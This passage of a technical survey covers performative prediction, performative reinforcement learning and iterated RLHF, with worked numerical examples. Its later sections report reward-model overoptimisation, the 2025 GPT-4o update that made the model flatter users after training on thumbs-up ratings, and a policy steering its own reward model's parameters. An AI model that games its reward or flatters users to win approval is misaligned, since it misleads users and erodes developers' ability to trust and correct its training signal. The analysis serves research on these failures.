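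Brown and colleagues also define the optimal model over the long run, as the one with the lowest loss on the distribution that would eventually result if the bank kept using that model. Their bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is the one Perdomo and colleagues derived, again with ε/(1 − ε) in place of ε.

A bank could wait for applicants to adjust before each refit. Brown and colleagues tested this by simulating three groups of loan applicants with identical starting data. One group responded to the current model, another to the previous one, and the third to the one before that. Waiting three rounds between refits reduced the number of refits needed to reach the stable model when applicants responded weakly or moderately, but refitting every round reached it in fewer rounds at every response strength they tried.

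The slower groups did worse while the models were changing. At the moderate strength, over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest under ordinary retraining, and 2.09 per cent more when the bank waited. The whole gap came from how soon each group learned the rules, since the groups were otherwise the same, and it closed as the models settled.

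*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) models a setting where each example depends on the previous example as well as the current model. The bank sees one example at a time, takes one small gradient step and deploys the result. Under a fixed model, the sequence of examples settles into a long-run distribution. Li and Wai use this distribution as D(θ) and define the stable model on it.

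The gradients are biased because each example comes from people who have only partly adjusted to the current model. Li and Wai show that the average squared distance to the stable model still falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps if ε < m/L, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and small changes in the model change people's behaviour only slightly. Their limit on ε is higher than the one from Brown and colleagues, but they measure ε after people have fully adjusted. In the example with ε = 0.6, the sensitivity measured that way is 1.5, which breaks their condition as well.

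Slower adjustment makes the error bound larger but does not change the 1/k rate. In Li and Wai's credit simulation, five applicants at a time improved their features a little, and convergence was only slightly slower when each applicant's improvements were smaller.

### When the outside world changes too

*Partially Performative Prediction* adds a source of data that the model does not influence. In round t the distribution is

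D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t,

where P_t is the outside distribution and α_t is its share of the data. Because P_t can change, there may be no single model for retraining to settle on. The paper therefore defines a separate stable model for each round, the one that would be the best fit to its own data if that round's conditions lasted. It measures success by stability regret, the sum over all rounds of the deployed model's performative risk minus that of the current round's stable model.

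In Hardt's model, feedback makes outside change harder to track. Suppose outside interest raises a·f* for a video from 1 minute to 1.1, with b = 0.9. The stable prediction rises from 10 to 11, ten times as much as the outside change, and retraining needs many rounds to catch up. If a·f* keeps rising by 0.01 a round, the stable prediction rises by 0.1 a round and the deployed one stays a minute behind it. The paper's bound on the regret of retraining has the same form. It is proportional to the sum of the initial distance from the stable model and the total distance the stable model moves, divided by one minus the contraction factor.

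Outside change also makes the two-round estimate of b wrong. If a·f* jumps from 1 to 2 between the first two refits, the predictions go from 0 to 1 to 2.9. The ratio of the changes is 1.9, so the platform would estimate feedback at more than twice its true strength and calculate a negative stable prediction.

A large share of data from an outside group can help or hurt retraining, depending on how steady that group is. The paper tests this on records of 30,000 credit card customers, with simulated customers who adjust some of their features to the model and an outside group who do not. When the outside group's average features changed at random every round, retraining had lower regret if that group's share shrank quickly. When the outside group stayed the same, regret was lowest if it made up all of the data.

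Stability regret can be negative, because a stable model need not be optimal. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, a forecaster who keeps deploying θ = 0.3 has negative stability regret. The paper also defines regret against each round's performatively optimal model, which is easier to find when the outside share is large. Under the mixture dominance condition of Miller and colleagues, the performative risk has curvature of at least m − 2(1 − α_t)εL. For the shop whose promotion creates its own demand, m = L = 1 and ε = 0.75, so this bound is −0.5 when every customer responds to promotion. If half of them ignore it, the bound is 0.25, and the shop could find the best level of promotion by trying slightly different levels on each half of its customers and moving towards the better one.

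## Performative reinforcement learning

A video platform choosing what to show next has to consider how each choice affects what the visitor does afterward. A visitor who has watched the first part of a serial may stay for the second, while one who has watched a long film may leave. Reinforcement learning describes such problems as a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, the policy picks an action, the platform collects a reward r that depends on the state and the action, and the process moves to the next state according to transition probabilities P.

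Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the rewards r and transitions P as fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both depend on the policy, so deploying π produces a process M(π) with rewards r_π and transitions P_π. If the platform shows so many serials that visitors tire of them, serials will bring in fewer minutes, and more visitors will leave after one.

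Let V(π′, M(π)) be the expected discounted reward that a policy π′ would collect in the process that deploying π produces. The two solution concepts carry over, with reward in place of loss. A policy π is performatively stable if

V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every π′,

and performatively optimal if

V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every π′.

Mandal and colleagues show that stable and optimal policies can differ, using a process with one state and two actions. If the policy plays action a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Whenever θ is above zero, b has the higher reward, so the best response is to always play b. The only stable policy is θ = 0, under which both actions have a reward of 0.5. The average reward per step is ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = ¼. With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy averages 0.525 per step, because playing a a quarter of the time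 raises b's reward to 0.55. A learner that retrained on those data would stop playing a, and b's reward would fall back to 0.5.

The stable policy in this example is fragile. At θ = 0 both actions give the same reward, so the data provide no reason to prefer b, and a learner that broke the tie the other way would always choose a and receive a reward of 0.3.

### Counting visits

The total reward is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, so the convergence proof for supervised learning does not apply directly. Mandal and colleagues instead work with the occupancy measure d(s, a), the discounted number of times the policy visits state s and takes action a there. The total reward is the sum of d(s, a)·r(s, a), which is linear in d. Dividing d(s, a) by the discounted number of visits to s recovers the policy.

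An occupancy measure has to obey a balance equation in each state:

Σ_a d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} d(s′, a′)·P(s | s′, a′).

The left side is the number of visits to s, and the right side is the chance of starting there, ρ(s), plus the discounted arrivals from other steps. If rewards and transitions change continuously with d, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that a stable occupancy measure exists, as it did for supervised models.

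To get convergence as well, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² from the total reward, where λ is now the weight of the penalty. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of λ and favours policies that spread their visits evenly over states and actions.

The supervised proof compared two refits, A and B, by moving along the line between them, and it relied on A being available when the learner chose B. In performative reinforcement learning, A may not be available. Suppose visitors start on the platform's site, each video keeps them there with probability 0.8, and γ = 0.9. The discounted number of visits to the "on site" state is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6. If the next policy annoys visitors and the probability falls to 0.5, the discounted number of visits cannot exceed about 1.8. No policy can then produce the old occupancy measure, so the inequality that compared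 A with B no longer holds.

The repair is to attach a price h(s) to each state's balance equation and solve for the prices. For given prices, the best number of visits to each pair is

d(s, a) = [r(s, a) − h(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)·h(s′)] / λ,

or zero if this is negative. The dual problem is to find the prices at which these visits satisfy the balance equations. Any list of prices is permissible whatever the transitions are, so changing P alters the dual objective but not the set of options. Mandal and colleagues show that this objective is strongly convex and that its gradient responds smoothly to P near the optimal prices. They then rerun the contraction argument on the prices and convert the result back into visits.

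### How large the penalty has to be

Let ε_r and ε_p be the most that the rewards and the transitions can change per unit change in the occupancy measure, and let S be the number of states. The theorem states that retraining with the penalty converges to a stable occupancy measure if

λ > 12·S^1.5·(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

With twice this λ and γ = 0.9, retraining gets within 0.01 of the stable point in at most 31 rounds.

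The required penalty is very large even for a small problem. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and fixed transitions, λ has to exceed about 75,900. If two actions lead to the same next state and one has a reward 1 point higher, the formula for d makes their visits differ by 1/λ, or 0.000013, out of a total of 10. The rewards therefore have almost no effect on the resulting policy. Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the penalized solution is from stability under the original rewards, but without its constant that bound is about 316,000 here, while no policy can collect more than 10 in total if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

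Most of this penalty comes from the proof. When transitions are fixed, the set of possible occupancy measures does not change, so the supervised argument applies directly. The curvature is λ, the gradient changes one for one with the rewards, and retraining converges if ε_r < λ. In the ten-state example, any λ above 0.01 guarantees convergence.

The one-state example confirms this. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, its sensitivity in terms of visits is 0.02, and the penalized refit after deploying θ is

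½ − 0.02θ/λ,

or zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.01, retraining alternates between 0 and 0.5. With λ = 0.04, it goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 and settles at ⅓, where the policy earns 0.522 a step. That is more than the unpenalized stable policy earns, because the penalty happens to push θ towards the optimum. The theorem's condition would require λ above 4,800. The policy would then be a fair coin toss to five decimal places, and it would earn 0.5.

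When the transitions respond to the policy, a large penalty may not help. Suppose a platform shows either serials or one-off videos. A one-off always ends the visit. A serial keeps the visitor on the site if serials make up at most 60 per cent of what the platform shows, and ends the visit if they make up at least 70 per cent. Between those shares, the chance that the visitor stays falls steadily. Once the visitor has left, the platform still has two actions, but neither has any effect. If every action in every state earns the same reward, every policy collects the same total, so the penalized refit is the policy that spreads state-action visits most evenly, whatever the size of the penalty.

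If γ = 0.9 and serials keep visitors on the site, that policy shows serials 81 per cent of the time. Deploying it makes serials end the visit. The most even policy then shows them 50 per cent of the time, which makes serials keep visitors on the site again. Retraining alternates between the two policies forever, whatever the value of λ. The sensitivity ε_p in this example is large but finite, so the theorem as stated would imply convergence for a large enough penalty. The theorem seems to need a separate limit on ε_p.

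The same paper's theorem for gradient steps limits ε_p, which has to be below about 0.00000014 for ten states and γ = 0.9. After each step, the learner moves to the nearest occupancy measure that the new transitions allow. The theorem sets the step size at 1/λ, so a gradient step and a full refit both give the feasible occupancy measure closest to r/λ. The theorem therefore also covers full retraining, and in the ten-state example it requires a λ of only about 512.

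### The grid world and the data problem

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid in which several agents steer one actor towards a goal. The learning agent, called the principal, proposes a direction at each step, and the other agents, called followers, can overrule it by majority. Ordinary cells carry a penalty of 0.01, slightly worse cells 0.02 and dangerous cells 0.5, and a follower receives a penalty of 0.05 each time it intervenes. Each follower plans on its own randomly altered copy of the grid. The followers react to the principal's policy, so the principal faces a different decision process whenever it changes that policy.

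A parameter β sets how sharply the followers react. With λ = 1, retraining converged when their responses were smoother but not at β = 200. With β = 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ grew. Repeated gradient steps converged when the step size was small and diverged when it was much larger than 1/λ. Each effect went in the direction the theory predicts, and convergence occurred at penalties small enough that the rewards still had some influence.

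In those runs the principal knew the followers' new policy exactly. A real learner observes only what happens when it follows its deployed policy, so each refit is an offline reinforcement learning problem: finding a better policy from records of another one. Mandal and colleagues assume that the best response never visits any state-action pair more than B times as often as the deployed policy does. If the platform shows documentaries 1 per cent of the time and the best response would show them half the time, B is at least 50. The assumption also means that the best response never takes an action that the deployed policy never takes.

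The number of samples needed per round grows with B² and with 1/δ⁴, where δ is the permitted distance from the stable point, so halving δ requires 16 times as many samples. In the gridworld experiment, more trajectories brought the learner closer to the stable policy. With 500 or 1,000 trajectories per round, solving a sampled version of the Lagrangian problem worked better than estimating the transitions and planning with the estimates.

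The penalty has a side benefit here. It discourages the learner from abandoning an action, and an abandoned action produces no data.

### Slow responses and large state spaces

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the environment adjust gradually, as Brown and colleagues did for prediction. The rewards and transitions in each round depend on the deployed policy and on the previous round's rewards and transitions. If the dependence on the previous round is a contraction, the rewards and transitions converge to a limit when the policy is kept fixed. A policy is stable if it is optimal for the limit it produces.

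They compare ordinary retraining with delayed retraining, Brown and colleagues' procedure, which waits several rounds before each refit. Waiting permits a smaller penalty when the environment responds weakly to the policy. Their own method, mixed delayed retraining, also waits but trains on samples from every round in which the policy was in place. This saves data when the environment changes slowly, because earlier rounds resemble the latest one. If 90 per cent of the previous environment's differences carry over and each policy stays for 20 rounds, the mixed method can use about an eighth as many samples per round as delayed retraining under the paper's bounds. In their simulations the mixed method converged fastest and found the best policies.

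All these results assume a table with an entry for every state, which is impossible for a platform with millions of videos and viewing histories. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each state and action by D known features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Its penalty applies to a policy's average features instead of its visits. Many different occupancy measures can have the same average features, so the objective loses its curvature. Mandal and Radanović therefore have to assume that the difference in features between any two feasible occupancy measures is at least some fixed proportion of the difference between the measures themselves.

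The number of samples then depends on D and not on the number of states. The theorem requires both a large enough penalty and a cap on how strongly the transitions respond, which rules out the serials example. It also allows a much smaller λ. In the ten-state example, if every state and action is treated as its own feature, λ has to exceed about 0.03 instead of 75,900.

Their paper also covers a leader and a follower that both act in the same process, as in the grid. The follower chooses better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best one. Its response to the leader is therefore smooth, which gives the sensitivity limits the theorem needs.

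### Reaching the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, search for the optimal policy with a derivative-free method. At each step, the method deploys slightly altered policies to estimate the slope of the total reward, then moves the current policy a small way towards the policy that mostly plays the most promising action in each state.

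Climbing this way can end at a point that is only locally best. Chen and Huang rule this out by adding an entropy bonus with weight w, which rewards the policy for being random. They prove that if w is large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds, every point with no uphill direction is the optimum of the objective with the bonus. The proof also requires that the environment change smoothly with the policy and that every policy visit every state often enough.

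In the one-state example with ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the condition requires w to be at least 11.3. With w = 11.3, the best policy plays action a 49.6 per cent of the time and earns 0.5009 a step, achieving only about 3 per cent of the possible gain over the stable policy. This example needs no bonus, because the average reward is already concave in θ. With w = 0.1, the best policy plays a about a third of the time and earns 0.522 a step.

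The number of policy evaluations that Chen and Huang's method needs grows with the inverse fourth power of the permitted shortfall. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 10,000 evaluations, and each one requires deploying a policy and waiting for the environment to respond. A platform whose users need a month to adjust could not run that many. Chen and Huang report that the method beat retraining in a simulation.

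Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, avoid some of this trial and error by modelling the environment. They split the gain from a new policy into what it would gain in the old environment, the effect of the change in rewards, and the effect of the change in transitions. Retraining uses only the first part, but their gradient includes all three, so the learner needs a model of how rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy's parameters. In their simulations, their method earned more reward than those of Mandal and colleagues and of Rank and colleagues.

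The guarantee is much weaker than the paper's emphasis on optimality suggests. It allows the final policy's total reward to fall short of the optimum by up to 1/(1 − γ) plus a small error. With γ = 0.9, the first term is 10. In the one-state example, the optimal policy collects a total of 5.25 and the stable one 5, so even a policy that earned nothing would meet the guarantee.

### Randomizing over policies

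Farina and Perdomo showed that a supervised learner who randomizes among models can reach stability no matter how abruptly people respond. Mandal (2026) reports in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this result does not fully carry over to decisions with several steps.

The paper's counterexample can be told as a story about a courier who has to cross two rivers, each by a left or a right bridge. Robbers learn the courier's policy and wait on the same side at both rivers, choosing the side that gives the courier the lower chance of getting through. A courier who meets them gets through half the time. Suppose the courier alternates daily between two policies, both almost a coin toss, one leaning slightly left and the other slightly right. The robbers are then on the left half the time, and the courier gets through each crossing with probability about 0.75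 and both with probability about 0.5625.

Changing the choice at one river gains nothing, because the gain on days when the robbers are on the other side equals the loss on the remaining days. But if the robbers' daily positions stayed the same, a courier who always went left would be certain to survive on half the days and would survive a quarter of the time on the rest, for an average survival probability of 0.625. Mandal proves that every mixture of policies leaves a gap like this. The advantage disappears with a single river, where always going left gives 0.75, the same as the coin toss.

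He therefore distinguishes global stability, which compares the mixture of deployed policies with every other policy, from local stability, which weights each alternative action by how often the deployed policy reaches the state. Local stability requires no assumption about the environment. The algorithm raises the probability of each action according to its long-run value and the number of visits to the state, then mixes all the policies it has deployed. The stability gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. For 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, where the most any policy can collect is 10, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 after about 69,000 deployments.

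For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transitions from any state and action stay within a total distance ε_P of some reference. They can change in any way within that distance, and rewards can respond in any way. A similar algorithm then reaches a gap of at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.9 this is 900ε_P, so ε_P must be about 0.001 for the bound to fall to 1. The paper describes a gap of this size as unavoidable, but the matching lower bound covers only learners that see at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories, where K is the number of actions. With K = 20 and ε_P = 0.1, that is 83 trajectories. In the courier example, a gap remains however much data the learner has, but it grows with ε_P² and is much smaller than the paper's bound when ε_P is small.

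### Is this ordinary reinforcement learning?

A sceptic could say that the decision process was missing a variable. A state is supposed to contain everything that affects what happens next, including viewers' tastes. If the state includes them, the rule by which videos change tastes is fixed, and an ordinary learner can plan with it. The loan example in Basu and colleagues fits this description. Each round, the population's average credit score moves part of the way towards a level that depends on the bank's approval rate. If the state includes that average, the process stays the same when the bank changes its policy.

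The objection is mathematically correct, and it extends to gradual shifts in general. In the framework of Rank and colleagues, if the whole environment is treated as the state and the deployed policy as the action, the rule that produces the next environment is fixed.

It is much less useful in practice, because the learner has to observe the state. A bank can calculate an average credit score, which is a single number, but an environment with 10 states and 4 actions consists of 400 numbers (40 rewards and 360 independent transition probabilities). The learner observes only one move from one such environment to another per deployment. If viewers do not influence one another, a platform that models each viewer separately gets far more data, but its records do not include viewers' tastes.

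Some people also respond to the policy itself before it acts on them. The robbers move when they learn which side the courier favours, and loan applicants study a published rule before applying. The state would have to include people's beliefs about the policy to capture this.

Putting tastes into the state also changes the learner's objective. Suppose a new viewer watches a documentary for 10 minutes and a prank video for 6. After one prank video their taste changes permanently, and they watch each prank video for 12 minutes and each documentary for 2. With γ = 0.9, showing only documentaries earns 100 discounted minutes. Showing only pranks earns 6 + 0.9 × 120, or 114, so the ordinary optimal policy changes the viewer's taste. This holds whenever γ is above ⅔.

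If the state leaves out viewers' tastes, the platform has two stable policies, showing only documentaries and showing only pranks, because viewers prefer whichever one they are shown. A platform that starts with documentaries and retrains keeps showing them, because its data contain no reward for changing viewers' tastes. The performatively optimal policy and the ordinary learner both show pranks, because both account for the gain from changing those tastes.

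The designers could keep tastes in the state and penalize the learner for changing them. In this example, a penalty of more than 14 minutes per viewer would make documentaries the best choice again. The platform would have to measure changes in taste, and someone would have to decide which ones to penalize, since coming to enjoy documentaries is also a change in taste.

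## Reward models retrained on earlier models' outputs while preferences stay fixed

A video platform can change the preferences it learns from, for example by showing prank videos until viewers prefer them. A chatbot may also change its users' preferences, but its developer can face a feedback loop even if it doesn't. The deployed model writes the responses that people compare and can affect which people keep giving feedback, so the next reward model can be wrong about what users want.

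With enough flexibility and unlimited comparisons of every possible response, a reward model would learn the same scores whatever mix of responses the language model wrote. Real reward models are too small to match every preference and learn from a limited number of comparisons, so their scores depend on which responses were compared. If all the comparisons involve 200-word answers, the score of a 600-word answer is an extrapolation, and policy training favours any answers the reward model overrates.

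### Ratings from ChatGPT's users

Developers adopted iterated RLHF partly to correct reward models' errors on responses that were rare in their training data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the practice to 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found their reward models unreliable for high-scoring responses and attributed this to a lack of data on them. They collected new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, deliberately letting the deployed model influence the data.

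OpenAI has described a feedback loop that runs through users' ratings of its models. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted that week, explains that the company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this update relied too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a new reward signal based on those ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

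These ratings depend on the deployed model in both ways. Users can rate only responses the model wrote, and only people who still use ChatGPT and press the button provide ratings.

OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The trial compared models by users' reactions to each one, but it measured approval, which a flattering model can raise without being more useful.

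These posts are good evidence that ratings of a deployed model's outputs enter later training, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed to the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The posts also describe one bad update rather than an error that grew over several rounds.

### Four rounds with a fixed judge

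To study repeated rounds, Wolf and colleagues replaced human raters with a fixed reward model of 7 billion parameters, so the preferences stayed the same and only the responses could change. They trained a policy of 410 million parameters using reward models of 70 or 160 million. They ran four rounds of iterated RLHF, each with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of policy training, and set the KL weight κ to 0.0001.

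The experiments measured overoptimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising according to the small reward model while the judge's score falls. Overoptimisation was severe after one round, when the judge gave negative average scores to policies whose KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200, meaning that a typical response from the policy was roughly e^200 times more likely than under the starting model. After four rounds, policies at similar distances still had positive scores. The gap between the small model's scores and the judge's narrowed each round, though only slightly after the third, and never closed.

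Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. On the video platform, keeping old data slowed learning because old watch times reflected the effects of old predictions. Here the old comparisons remained correct because the judge had not changed. Some of the advantage came from having more data. Training on a sample from all rounds, limited to the size of one round, worked only slightly better than training on the latest round alone.

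Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful. With 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their parameters did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results from keeping all the data.

Restarting the policy from the original model every round was the safest choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score from the judge did not exceed zero in the third or fourth rounds.

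A formula for the ideal RLHF policy helps to explain this. As Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, note, the policy that exactly maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/κ),

where π_ref is the reference model and r(y) is the score of response y. If each round takes the last policy as its reference, the scores add up. After four rounds the policy is proportional to

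π_ref(y) · exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y) + r₃(y) + r₄(y))/κ).

If the first reward model overrated a response by one point, the response still has that extra point in the fourth round, unless later reward models underrate it. Four rounds with the same reward model would also have the same effect as one round with a quarter of the KL weight. Starting each round from the original model avoids both problems.

### How far a small change in scores can move the policy

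In their appendix, Wolf and colleagues treat the reward model itself as a performative predictor. Deploying a reward model with parameters φ means training a policy on its scores, so D(φ) is the distribution of prompts and responses that this policy produces.

They doubt that retraining is guaranteed to converge to a performatively stable reward model, arguing that the map from φ to the data is generally not ε-sensitive. A small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that training finds, so there may be no limit on how far the data move per unit change in φ.

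For an exactly solved policy, however, there is a limit whenever κ is above zero. The calculation that follows is not in their paper. Suppose that two reward models, r and r′, never differ by more than Δ in their score for any response. Let π and π′ be the exact policies for them, with the same reference model and the same κ. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses, and it satisfies

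TV(π, π′) ≤ Δ/(2κ).

The proof uses the path r + s(r′ − r), which goes from r to r′ as s goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating the formula for the policy shows that the probability of each response y changes at the rate π_s(y)·(h(y) − h̄), where π_s is the policy at s, h = (r′ − r)/κ, and h̄ is the average of h under π_s. The total variation distance therefore grows no faster than half the average of |h − h̄|. That average is at most the standard deviation of h, which is at most Δ/κ because h always lies between −Δ/κ and Δ/κ. The distance therefore grows at a rate of at most Δ/(2κ) while s goes from 0 to 1, which gives the bound.

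If κ = 1, changing every score by up to 0.001 moves the policy by at most 0.0005. At the κ of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, the bound for the same change is 5, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. A change that small can still move the policy a long way at this κ. If the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 50 per cent and their scores are equal, raising one score by 0.001 raises that response's probability to 99.995 per cent.

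The bound on the policy also limits the sensitivity of the data. Suppose that a unit change in φ changes any score by at most v, and that no two comparison records are more than a distance u apart. Each record contains two responses, which can double the total variation distance, so ε is at most uv/κ. For a loss with curvature m and smoothness L, the convergence condition ε < m/L therefore holds if

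κ > uvL/m.

A large enough KL weight thus guarantees convergence, as a large enough penalty did for occupancy measures. It also has the same drawback, because a heavily penalized policy stays close to its reference model whatever the rewards are. Wolf and colleagues are right that the theorem gives no assurance in their setting, but this is because ε is too large, not because no ε exists.

The calculation is also limited because a neural reward model's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters, and a policy after 6,000 training steps is not the exact solution. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the bound.

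### A policy that anticipates the next reward model

A policy trained on a stable reward model can still give poor answers, although Wolf and colleagues say that such a model would not be overoptimised. Suppose users value an answer of x hundred words at U(x) = 4x − x², which peaks at 4 for 200 words. The reward model scores an answer as wx, and each refit chooses w to match the value of the current answers, so w = U(x)/x = 4 − x. The policy maximises wx − κx²/2, where κ = 0.2 and the second term is a penalty that stands in for the KL term.

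When answers are 100 words long, w is 3. Longer answers get higher scores, so the policy makes its answers a little longer each round. At 200 words w is still 2, and the answers keep growing until they reach 333 words, where the extra score for a longer answer no longer exceeds the extra penalty. The reward model is now stable, and it scores the policy's answers exactly right, so its performative risk is zero. It is therefore also performatively optimal as a predictor, even though users value the answers at only 2.2.

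Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, attribute this kind of failure to the policy's objective. They model iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the reward model follows by refitting to the policy's responses. Ordinary policy training treats the current reward model as fixed, so it ignores how the policy's responses affect the next refit. Gauthier et al. call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

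In the example, the ordinary slope of the policy's objective is w − κx, or 4 − x − κx. But each extra hundred words also lowers the next w by 1, which lowers the whole answer's score by x. Including that effect gives a slope of 4 − 2x − κx, which is zero at 182 words. Users value an answer of that length at 3.97.

For a general policy, Gauthier and colleagues show that a leader would maximize, in place of r(y), the effective reward

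r(y) + g·I(y).

Here I(y) is the influence of response y, the direction and amount by which the reward model's parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g measures how much the policy's average score rises per unit change in each parameter. Their product is therefore how much producing y more often changes the policy's average score after the next refit. Gauthier and colleagues call this effect parameter steering because the policy steers the reward model's parameters rather than people.

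A policy that takes account of its effect on its own reward model can give better answers, and squared error offers a simple explanation. If a reward model is fitted by squared error, with an adjustable constant term and no penalty on its parameters, its average prediction equals the average true score on its training data. After the model is refitted on the policy's responses, their average predicted score therefore equals their average true score, so a policy that maximizes its score after the refit maximizes true value. This equality does not hold exactly for Bradley-Terry comparisons. It also depends on fixed preferences, since a policy that could change the judges would have an incentive to do so.

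Foresighted policy optimization, the remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, adds an estimate of the missing term to the reward. An exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with a row for every reward-model parameter, which is too expensive for large models. Under squared error, their approximation is

−(r(y) − U(y))·‖∇r(y)‖²,

where ∇r(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the score of overrated responses and raises the score of underrated ones. Developers do not know U, so the paper also offers a version that uses the change in a response's score between the last two reward models. If the latest refit lowered the score, the correction lowers it further.

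### Does the correction work?

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the approximation with a policy that chooses ten numbers, where one particular combination has the highest true score. With a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary iterated RLHF moved towards that combination and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it.

Two simpler changes also helped. Replacing the reward model's two layers of 32 units with two layers of 256 largely eliminated the problem, and so did keeping all earlier training data. Keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also found that keeping all the comparisons worked best and that larger reward models did better.

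The main text attributes the failure to retraining on the policy's outputs, which it says reinforces the reward model's errors. But if the judgements are accurate, retraining should lower the score of an overrated response. An appendix to the same paper gives a more plausible explanation, in which the reward model corrects one error only after the policy has moved on to other responses that the reward model overrates. A larger reward model that retains what it learned from old data would leave fewer such responses for the policy to find.

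The second test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. Afterwards, another language model compared the answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins for the first method | Wins for the second method | Ties |
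|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeller's judgements vs ordinary iterated RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction using the last two reward models vs ordinary iterated RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Correction using the labeller's judgements vs correction using the last two reward models | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The largest gain came from a method that developers could not use with human raters, because it requires the labeller's judgement of every candidate response before choosing one. Ordinary iterated RLHF was run without this information. The practical version won 55 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. That result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the test accounts only for variation between questions, and the experiment used a single random seed for training.

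The labeller was also a frozen copy of the model that the policy started from, and it scored each response by the probability it assigned to the text. A method that stayed closer to the starting model might have won for that reason alone. All three methods scored about the same on general knowledge tests. I think the experiment shows that the correction is feasible in a language model, but gives little indication of how much the correction would help with human judges.

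The mathematics requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked this condition in their small neural network, and it failed at all 81 points they examined. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the correction calculated with the full matrix.

### Users who stop giving feedback

In all these experiments the judge labels every pair it receives, but real users can leave. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that train on their own outputs while earlier deployments influence what data arrive. In its example, a model keeps serving one group of users badly, so the developer collects fewer queries from that group.

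A small model shows how the loss of feedback can compound. Suppose half of a chatbot's users mostly want brief answers and half mostly want detailed ones. Given both, 80 per cent of each group picks its favoured style. The reward model gives each style a single score for all users, and each group gives feedback in proportion to how often the chatbot answers in its favoured style.

If the chatbot starts by giving brief answers 55 per cent of the time, 55 per cent of the feedback comes from people who favour brevity, and people choose the brief answer in 53 per cent of all comparisons. With a reference model that uses both styles equally and κ = 0.2, the next policy gives brief answers 65 per cent of the time, rising to 85 and then 99 per cent in the following two rounds. Nobody's preferences change, and the reward model matches the feedback perfectly in every round.

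A higher κ can prevent this. At κ = 1, the share of brief answers falls from 55 to 53 to 52 per cent and continues towards 50. In this example, retraining brings the share back to 50 per cent only if κ is above 0.6.

A developer who knew the size of each group could instead give more weight to feedback from the group that responds less, as long as some of its members still responded. Wang and colleagues propose a different remedy, reward-based rejection sampling. Methods of this kind use a reward score to decide which generated examples to keep for training. They can change the mix of the model's own outputs, but they cannot add the questions that missing users would have asked.

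### When users choose the training data

Users can also shape the next model without anyone fitting a reward model. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user can choose one to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the public dataset JourneyDB collects the pictures that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from their choices.

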